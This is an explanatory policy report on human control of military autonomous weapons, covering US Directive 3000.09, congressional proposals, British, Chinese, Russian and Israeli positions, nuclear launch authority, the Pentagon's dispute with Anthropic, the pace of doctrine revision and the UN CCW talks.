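In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one at a time, like the eight fast missiles that left an officer time for three decisions. Human approval is least practical in such attacks, so the exemption for crewed ships and bases drops the senior review. The weapon still has to pass testing and legal review.

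A Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending a base against ballistic missiles, appears to meet the conditions for the exemption. Limiting the exemption to equipment targets would not have protected the airmen whom Patriots killed in 2003, because the computers had classified their jets as missiles. For such weapons, protection has to come from testing and training.

Congress has left the review to the Pentagon but asked for more information about it. Lawmakers required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, then annual reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must also report each waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that if officials report a six-month waiver and then keep extending it, nothing in these rules clearly obliges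 them to tell Congress again.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which could mean tighter human control or simply that no supplier's software should refuse an officer's instruction.

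### What the Senate committee proposed

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of this one into law through the annual defence bill, for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and said more about what it requires. Weapons would need:

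- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data
- a way for people to intervene or end the use of force
- fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The committee also wanted a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It wanted a ban on letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not oppose autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

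A weapon with a human on the loop would comply, since none of this would require a human in the loop. But the text appears stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that nobody supervises. With no link to an operator, the munitions over the valley would not comply unless the Pentagon could argue that setting limits before launch counts as supervision. It is unclear whether the operator must be able to intervene throughout the attack or only when the link works.

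The records could matter most for software that recommends targets, because they could show, for example, whether Maven recommended the school in Minab. Engineers can log a model's inputs, version and score. Recording its "logic" is harder if nobody can explain how a trained model reached the score.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The Coons-Reed bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), would require the defense secretary to sort weapons by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to troops and civilians. Operators would need a means to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, already call for the power to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, so the bill would mostly have made an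 existing commitment legally binding.

A testing requirement does little without people to carry out the tests. The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds in its budget request.

The House took a lighter approach. Its draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Those procedures would at least have answered the question left open after Minab of who approved the target. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate U.S. House proposal, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), states that a weapon remains autonomous even if an operator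 can override it.

### The negotiated bill

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text, which draws on its June bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day.

The human supervision rules in the Senate's June text may not have survived negotiation, because negotiators regularly drop or rewrite provisions that one chamber has approved. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists these rules late in the bill, under "Requirements for human oversight of use of force" and in a neighbouring section on policy for autonomous weapons. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has early sections on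 standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones and on operational autonomy for uncrewed surface vessels. Those sections deal with buying and developing equipment, and they do not show that the bill contains the Senate's supervision rules, targeting records or nuclear ban. Those three remain committee proposals unless the final act contains them.

### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

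Other governments also promise a human role in terms that could allow attacks nobody has approved. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence explained that this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on how a system operates. If such limits are enough, the munitions over the valley might meet the requirement.

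Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee asked for an official definition of "fully autonomous", but the government declined to adopt one, which makes it difficult to hold the government to its statement.

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, work without human control through the whole task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build. Adding a stop button or freezing the software would be enough to exempt a weapon, and indiscriminate weapons are already illegal.

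The same paper describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The munitions over the valley are in neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category, because nobody can suspend them but their software does not learn in flight. China's position would be much stricter if it banned every weapon outside the acceptable category.

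Russia agrees that people should keep control but wants each state to decide how. In its papers for the UN talks, it lists possible methods, including limits on targets, time and area and the power to intervene, and rejects "meaningful human control" as a political notion. Russia has also defined autonomous weapons as uncrewed devices "other than ordnance", which might exclude a drone that destroys itself when it attacks. The operators of the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had limited its target and area. Those limits might be enough under Russia's account of control, although the law of war would still forbid an attack on a civilian petrol station.

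Israel, like the United States, prefers the term "human judgment", but it has no public counterpart to the American Directive 3000.09. Its military says analysts must examine each target independently. This is stricter than the American requirement because it puts a human in the loop for every target that software proposes. But the rule is in internal orders, and the officers who used Lavender described the army's requirements differently.

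| State | What it officially asks for | Would the munitions over the valley pass? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, after senior review or with a waiver |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Possibly, if limits count as involvement |
| China | A ban on weapons with five features | Probably not banned, but not "acceptable" either |
| Russia | Control by methods each state chooses | Yes |
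| Israel | Human judgment, with independent checks of proposed targets | Unclear from public statements |

These rules are statements of policy, which a government can interpret loosely during a war. Outsiders can check some of them more than others. The American directive, for example, names the officials who must approve a weapon, so Congress knows whom to question.

### Why nuclear weapons are different

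Governments make a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification, and Russia was not a party to it.

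The American commitment is broader than the one with China because it includes the information that reaches the president. Under the wording agreed with China, a president could personally order a launch after software had detected the attack, judged it real and drafted the response. The Senate committee's ban similarly covered the decision to launch or detonate but not the use of AI to select nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

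The president does not have to launch before an incoming missile lands, although time pressure alone would seem to favour automation here too. A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. By the time officers have confirmed the warning and reached the president, perhaps ten minutes remain. But US submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate hours or days later, whereas a ship that holds its fire against an incoming missile may sink. The submarines therefore give the president time to decide, much as a radar aircraft does for a ship's crew, though a leader who fears losing missiles on land may still feel pressed to fire them.

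A mistake would also be far worse than a wasted interceptor. Suppose an automatic launch system faced ten serious false alarms a year and judged 99.99 percent of them correctly, which would be excellent accuracy for air defence. It would have a 0.1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake each year, and about a 4 percent chance over 40 years.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. A designer could have programmed that rule, but only after thinking of it in advance. Petrov's case does not prove that officers would always be so careful, and a less patient leader might have believed the warning.

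If a nuclear launch requires a human in the loop, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the people who can order it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch passed automatically to a small crew in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

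There are also few nuclear decisions to make, so a human can approve a launch order without the backlog that arises when software proposes hundreds of targets a day. And leaders have a personal reason to keep the power to approve launches, since a system that launches by itself would take it from them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An AI supplier can try to impose stricter limits than the government's by writing them into a contract. Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included the line "speed wins" and called for contracts that would permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions.

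Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Because his objection was about reliability, better test results could in time have answered it.

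Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. A supplier that can forbid a use might withdraw its software during a war, and voters cannot remove its executives. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. By their account, Amodei answered that they could call the company to work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile defence. Whichever account is right, nobody can negotiate contract terms while a missile is in flight, so an exception for missile defence has to be in the contract beforehand.

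The Pentagon's assurance that it would follow existing law and policy did not settle the disagreement. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that attacks with nobody able to intervene, and Anthropic's terms did not allow such a weapon. The Pentagon can also change the directive without Anthropic's consent, which it would need to change a contract.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses that label for suppliers through which a foreign enemy might sabotage or spy on its systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the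 company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. In April, these rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and neither court had made a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses, but under the terms its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. As the Lieber Institute article notes, the agreement refers to existing policy. That policy calls for human judgment, and American diplomats reject the term "human control" in the UN talks, so the clause may forbid very little. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud,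 which may restrict the Pentagon more, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre.

Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons applied to weapons that act without people, not to decision support. It therefore did not cover the use of Claude in Maven during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

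## How fast do armed forces revise doctrine, policy and testing?

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, took effect seven weeks before Anthropic first released Claude to the public. Three years later, Claude was part of Maven and American forces were using it in a war, but the directive had not changed.

An engagement can take seconds, and developers update a model or a drone's software every few weeks or months, but governments take years to revise a directive or a doctrine. An outdated test standard has wider effects than a supervisor who reacts too slowly to control one shot, because it affects every weapon that officials approve under it.

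### How old the rules get

The revision interval is the time between one version of a rule and the next. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's second full version, replaced one dated 21 November 2012. The interval was about 122 months, with only minor changes in 2017. The number of model generations that one version has to cover is:

**generations per rule = revision interval ÷ time between model generations**

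If developers release a new generation every six months, the 2012 directive had to cover about 20 generations. Six months is a rough figure for large AI models. Software on a small drone can change much faster, and software on a warship more slowly.

| Document | Earlier version | Later version | Interval | Generations at six months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 | January 2023 | 122 months | 20 |
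| US joint targeting doctrine | January 2013 | September 2018 | 68 months | 11 |
| US joint targeting doctrine | September 2018 | April 2026 | 91 months | 15 |
| NATO joint targeting doctrine | April 2016 | November 2021 | 67 months | 11 |
| NATO strategy on AI | October 2021 | July 2024 | 33 months | 5 or 6 |

The second interval between editions of American targeting doctrine would be shorter if the Pentagon issued an edition in between that it did not publish. The 2018 edition is the latest that the public can read, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explainer by the software company SoftwareSeni.

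A rule can go a long time without revision and still be current. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official Pentagon article, that the core of the directive had not changed. A requirement for human judgment can apply to a new model as well as it did to an old one. The parts that depend on what weapons can do, such as definitions, exemptions and test methods, go out of date fastest.

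Tan gives the example of a semi-autonomous weapon that may attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that an operator has selected. If a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. If they may, they would be choosing among whatever tanks they find, some of which may never have belonged to the formation. This ambiguity mattered less when few weapons could search this way.

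CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover command software that selects targets and sends drones to attack them. Officials mostly apply the directive to drones and munitions, but in a networked force, software running elsewhere may select the target.

Staff may wait years for instructions after a government agrees on a principle. Britain published its policy on military AI in June 2022. The current version of JSP 936, which sets out how to apply that policy, is dated 13 November 2024, 29 months later. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers draft procedures for units because the formal doctrine process has not yet released any.

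### Why revision is slow

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and other scholars of technology call the gap between innovation and regulation the "pacing problem". Engineers can improve a product every week, while a legislature or ministry revises its rules only occasionally. Acting early is risky too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change is expensive. If a ministry had written detailed rules for AI targeting in 2012, they probably wouldn't have suited the systems built later.

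Revising joint doctrine also takes time because it applies to every service, and each one comments on the draft. Suppose ten offices each take three weeks to read it. A round of comments takes 30 weeks if they read it one after another, and three weeks if they read it at the same time. A serious objection can start another round.

Training takes even longer to update. Suppose a soldier takes a course written nine months earlier and then spends two years in the job. If the software changes every month and nobody retrains the soldier, the course will be 33 versions out of date by the end of those two years. Most of the changes may be trivial, but a soldier who learned that a "high confidence" label means 95 percent needs to know if an update has lowered it to 80.

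Late budgets also slow change. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, it usually extends the old one, and the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes under an extension. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal 2025 was the first year the military spent entirely under such an extension.

Project Maven began in April 2017, but the Pentagon did not move to make it a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding, until March 2026. By then every regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

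Career incentives encourage caution in some jobs and haste in others, but they rarely give anyone much reason to rewrite a test manual. An official who delays a weapon for another test rarely gets into trouble, while one who approves a weapon that kills friendly pilots might. An officer who runs a weapons programme for three years wants to deliver something before leaving, and a successor will have to deal with any fault that appears in the fourth year.

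Secrecy makes it harder to notice that a rule needs changing. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions about how the Pentagon was carrying out its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon disclosed little. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a list of a weapon's weaknesses. But secrecy also means that a researcher who knows how a model fails may never hear that the military uses it.

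### The torpedo that ran too deep

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a torpedo that often failed. Clay Blair, a journalist and former submariner, tells the story in *Silent Victory* (1975). The torpedo had a secret magnetic device meant to explode it beneath a ship's keel. The Navy had tested the device against a real hull only twice, in 1926, and it failed once. Torpedoes were expensive, so peacetime crews fired them with dummy warheads and recovered them.

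The Bureau of Ordnance tended to blame the crews when captains reported that the torpedoes it had developed were passing under ships or failing to explode. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine in Western Australia fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they were running about 11 feet too deep. The bureau accepted this finding in August.

Correcting the depth exposed a second fault, in the magnetic device, which Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off in June 1943. A third fault became obvious in July, when the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and most of them hit without exploding. Tests in Hawaii showed that the firing pin jammed when a torpedo struck squarely. Crews had a working fix by about September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

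The tests were quick and cheap, but the people responsible for the torpedo took a long time to believe the people using it. Hawley describes a partly similar case with Patriot, in which testers had found the misclassification problem before 2003 but little of what they knew reached the crews.

The Navy could change a rule quickly when it wanted to. A treaty required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy dropped that protection by ordering unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Planners had considered the change beforehand, so the order was less sudden than it looked. Still, the change was much faster than the Navy's repair of a weapon it badly wanted to work, which took almost two years.

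### Who adapts quickly

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) uses adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces take up an innovation before others. Adopting an innovation costs money and requires a force to reorganise. Horowitz judges a force's ability to reorganise by how much it invests in experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how old it is. An older organisation has had more time to develop habits and offices that depend on the current way of fighting.

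A small drone with a camera and a commercial chip costs little, so the theory suggests that many forces will buy one. They will differ more in whether they can reorganize their units around it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives an example of how large the gain can be. Using Maven, a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. A headquarters that installed Maven but kept all 2,000 in their old jobs would have gained much less.

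The theory is about how armies adopt military power, and their incentives to adopt safeguards are different. An army that falls behind in drones loses battles, and it can see what to copy from its rivals' success. Commanders may not see any harm from weak legal reviews, because most of the people they harm are civilians on the other side.

### Ukraine's shorter cycle

Ukraine and Russia keep changing their drones to get around each other's defences. Published estimates of how long a new drone or radio works before the other side counters it range from a few weeks to about three months. At one change every six weeks, there would have been about 88 changes while the 2012 directive was in force.

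Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones and hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine connects its drones through software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers added tools as soldiers needed them, including live video, secure messaging, identification of friendly forces and a way to keep drones out of each other's path.

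American programmes more often start with a grand design and spend years fitting old equipment into it. CSIS describes Army units still struggling with software that does not suit their work, even though the Pentagon has far more money than Ukraine. In May 2026 the Army brought large contractors to Fort Carson for a "Right to Integrate" sprint to get their systems to exchange data. Ukraine also had the advantage of building from scratch.

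Ukraine's formal rules also lagged behind practice. The government did not officially approve Delta for use across the armed forces until February 2023, about seven years after the volunteers started. Soldiers could adapt quickly partly because they did not wait for formal approval.

The Ukrainian cycle is a poor guide to how fast safeguards can change. If each of 400 drone types changed every six weeks, a reviewer would face about 67 changes a week. Feedback is also uneven. A pilot usually learns from the video within minutes whether a drone hit its target, and Ukraine rewards units for confirmed hits with points they can spend on new equipment. But the pilot may never learn that a truck they hit belonged to a farmer. A force that learns from hits every day and from wrongful attacks once a year will improve its accuracy much faster than its choice of targets.

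The right speed also depends on how much harm a bad update can do. If new software makes a small attack drone fly into a tree, the unit loses a few hundred dollars and tries another version, but a bad update to a Patriot battery could make it shoot down an airliner.

### What Washington changed in 2026

In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, and three days later he launched an AI Acceleration Strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects", as The Nation (2026) reported. The strategy aimed to give military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. According to a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, it also aimed to shorten the cycles for adding models and for operational testing. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached more than 1.3 million users within five months of launch.

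A 30-day goal does little harm if the model drafts emails. But if the model ranks targets and a proper test takes six weeks, it arrives before the test results unless testers shorten the test. The strategy mainly sped up use. Shorter test cycles could help safeguards if engineers automate the tests, but they could also mean fewer tests.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) gave officials 120 days both to change purchasing rules so that advanced models arrive faster and to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition.

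The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 lasted about 43 months if the Pentagon met the order's September deadline for updating it. The yearly review that follows would cut the number of model generations per version from 20 to two, provided that officials revise the outdated parts.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes the order as a loss of protection. The order did cancel a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with guidance that had banned some uses and required risk checks for others. But it also imposes new testing duties, whose effect depends on money and staff. For example, the order calls for an AI test range only if Congress pays for it.

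A fast revision can weaken a rule as easily as improve it. One week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid update to the directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg revealed the change in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises its report. Under the earlier procedures, a human operator starts each action. Under the new text, AI systems could start some steps themselves while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from military operations.

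SoftwareSeni describes this as a move from humans starting strikes to humans monitoring strikes that AI starts. That goes further than Amoussou's account, in which AI may start "certain steps", which could include requesting another satellite image. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Without the doctrine's text, outsiders cannot tell which steps the software may start or whether any of them need approval. The doctrine seems likely to speed up the use of AI. It keeps human supervision, but whether it adds any new safeguard is unclear.

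At least one service has already adopted the change. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), covering May to July, lists an Air Force targeting publication that incorporates the joint revisions. The Air Force therefore took only a few months to incorporate revisions that had taken years to write.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that it is meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. A memo of 30 November set these deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

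- by 4 December, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December, consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, begin initial operations

Creating careers in robotics could reduce one cause of delay, because officers who specialise in drones would no longer have to leave the field to be promoted. None of the reported milestones concerns testing, legal review or civilian harm. These may come later, since the memo is only one page long and is about setting up a headquarters, but by then the new command will have a commander, a budget and a mission to move quickly.

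| Measure | What it does for use | What it does for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, January | Brings in new models within 30 days | Shortens test cycles, with unclear effects |
| Targeting doctrine, April | Lets software start some steps | Keeps human supervision |
| Presidential order, June | Speeds up purchases | Requires test methods and a yearly review |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September | Puts drone efforts under one headquarters | Nothing in the reported milestones |

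Smaller changes followed the same pattern. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August, and it took effect eight days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, and soon reissued it with corrections (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

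### Fewer testers for more updates

The Pentagon's operational testing office was shrinking before the fiscal 2027 budget request proposed to cut its funds by two-thirds. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that the office duplicated other work. Testing would continue because the services have their own testers, but Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the services to judge weapons they were keen to buy.

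Suppose the office can examine 30 of the 60 software releases that matter each year. If it loses two-thirds of its capacity, it can examine ten. If developers then double the number of releases to 120, the share it examines falls from a half to one in twelve. Automated testing could make up some of the difference, but somebody has to build it and notice when an enemy changes in a way the tests don't cover.

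By contrast, the requested budget for autonomous weapons rose sharply. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to bring in drones, started with $225 million. The fiscal 2027 budget request sought roughly $54 billion for it, 240 times as much. The 2027 figures are requests, and Congress decides what each office gets.

### Unable or unwilling?

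One could conclude from this record that armed forces cannot keep up. The Senate Appropriations Committee criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine. The committee wants more drones and faster purchases, so it had no motive to exaggerate the delay to hold the technology back. Maven's nine years and the torpedo's 21 months also show that forces can be slow to adopt or repair things they want.

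The other reading is that armed forces move quickly on what their leaders care about, and that safeguards are the leaders' lowest priority. *Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center, a law institute in New York, argues that as the use of AI in war accelerates, the government has shown no matching urgency about its dangers. The 2026 record supports this. The administration was able to order a new directive in 90 days and plan a new command in a year, but it asked to cut its independent testers by two-thirds.

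However, safeguards do not always come last. General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009 and within about three weeks issued a directive restricting air strikes on homes. He believed that civilian deaths were losing the war and that protecting civilians therefore served a military purpose. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, said that people must be confident that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to SecurityWeek. Commanders have a practical interest in weapons that do not hit the wrong people, especially their own troops.

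The first reading explains why training and doctrine change slowly, since thousands of people have to learn something new. The second better explains which changes came first in 2026. Continuing to fund an existing test office requires no new technology or doctrine, so institutional slowness cannot explain a proposal to cut the office.

### Making rules that keep up

The Pentagon already sets a kind of expiry date on its directives, which its offices must reissue, revise or cancel within about ten years. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 appeared two months after the tenth anniversary of the first. The deadline evidently had some effect, which suggests that a shorter one would bring quicker revisions. But a yearly deadline can become a formality, with officials renewing the same text because a real revision takes too long.

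An expiry date is safer on the permission to use a weapon than on a safeguard. When the permission lapses, the weapon goes back to a more restricted mode, whereas it would stay in use with less protection if a safeguard lapsed. Suppose officials let a loitering munition attack rocket launchers without approval for six months, based on tests against farm trucks. If nobody repeats the tests, an operator has to approve each target again. This extends the human-in-the-loop principle to the institution, since the riskier use would stop unless officials renewed it. Commanders would press for extensions in wartime, so the rule would also need to limit how often officials could grant them.

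Rules that specify outcomes last longer than rules about particular machines. If a rule limited misidentified farm trucks to 2 percent, for example, engineers could replace the whole model without anyone rewriting the rule. The test conditions would still go out of date, as they did when the enemy in the valley started using tarpaulins. A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" also survives changes in technology, but only because it sets no result that a tester could measure.

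Continuous testing would keep the evidence current. CSIS recommends analysing each mission afterwards and assessing how and where autonomous systems fail as commanders give them more freedom. Limited range capacity makes continuous testing difficult. If ten weapons each get a monthly update and each update needs three weeks on a test range, the tests take 360 weeks of range time a year, or about seven ranges in constant use. A force could save the ranges for the updates that change a weapon's behaviour most and test the rest in simulation. It could also update weapons less often, though the Pentagon's 30-day target discourages this.

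Incident reporting can reveal faults that tests miss. An article in Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, under which investigators try to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA-run programme, with some protection from penalties. Military investigators would need access to logs and crews similar to that of civil investigators. They would often lack the wreckage because it lies in enemy territory. A force may also not know that it has killed the wrong person until a journalist or a relative tells it.

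Reports, including any in the Senate committee's proposed repository, help only if they reach the people who train crews and write software. The June order defines "AI incident response" as detecting, analysing and recovering from failures, but the term does not appear again in its public text. A duty to do this may be in the order's classified annex.

Acting quickly on a report can also introduce a new fault. Within ten days of the Tornado shootdown, commanders adopted a standby procedure for Patriot that apparently nobody had tested on a crew. The procedure contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

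## How have international forums framed human control, and what have they decided?

Diplomats have moved far more slowly than the commanders who changed the Patriot procedure. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years without deciding whether to write a treaty.

Most of these talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

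### From the loop to the "human element"

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings of experts over the next three years and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates and campaigners brought the loop terms into the first debates, along with Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control". In 2014 some delegations found the phrase useful, while others wanted to study it further.

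A rule requiring a human in the loop would have banned the automatic mode of the Phalanx, a weapon system that several participating states already had on their ships. Requiring "meaningful" human control avoided that problem but left open who would decide what "meaningful" meant.

By 2018 the group's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, was organising the discussion around "the human element". He set out the points at which people affect a weapon, from political decisions and research, through testing, training and command, to the attack and the assessment afterwards. Delegates who disagreed about human control over the attack could now discuss the other stages. They could also agree without settling that dispute, because a government can accept that people matter at every stage and still let a weapon choose its targets without human supervision.

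In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. Under them, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, people remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use. The principles come closest to human control when they refer to a responsible chain of "human command and control", but that phrase describes a military hierarchy rather than control over a particular attack. A commander who launched loitering munitions with no link back could satisfy it by taking responsibility for the launch.

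The group then had several options for the principles, including a binding treaty, a political declaration and a technical document without legal force, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. The Sixth Review Conference chose none of them in December 2021. In *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2021) named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban.

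The group agreed on somewhat more in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle and should, when necessary, limit the weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A commander can set these limits before an attack.

### The rolling text

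In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political statement, so states that wanted opposite results could both accept the task.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, revised a rolling text after each round of talks. Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combined "judgment", the word the Americans preferred, with "control", the word supporters of a treaty wanted. "Context-appropriate" reassured states that did not want the same rule for a ship's gun and a drone over a city. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what the whole phrase meant (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

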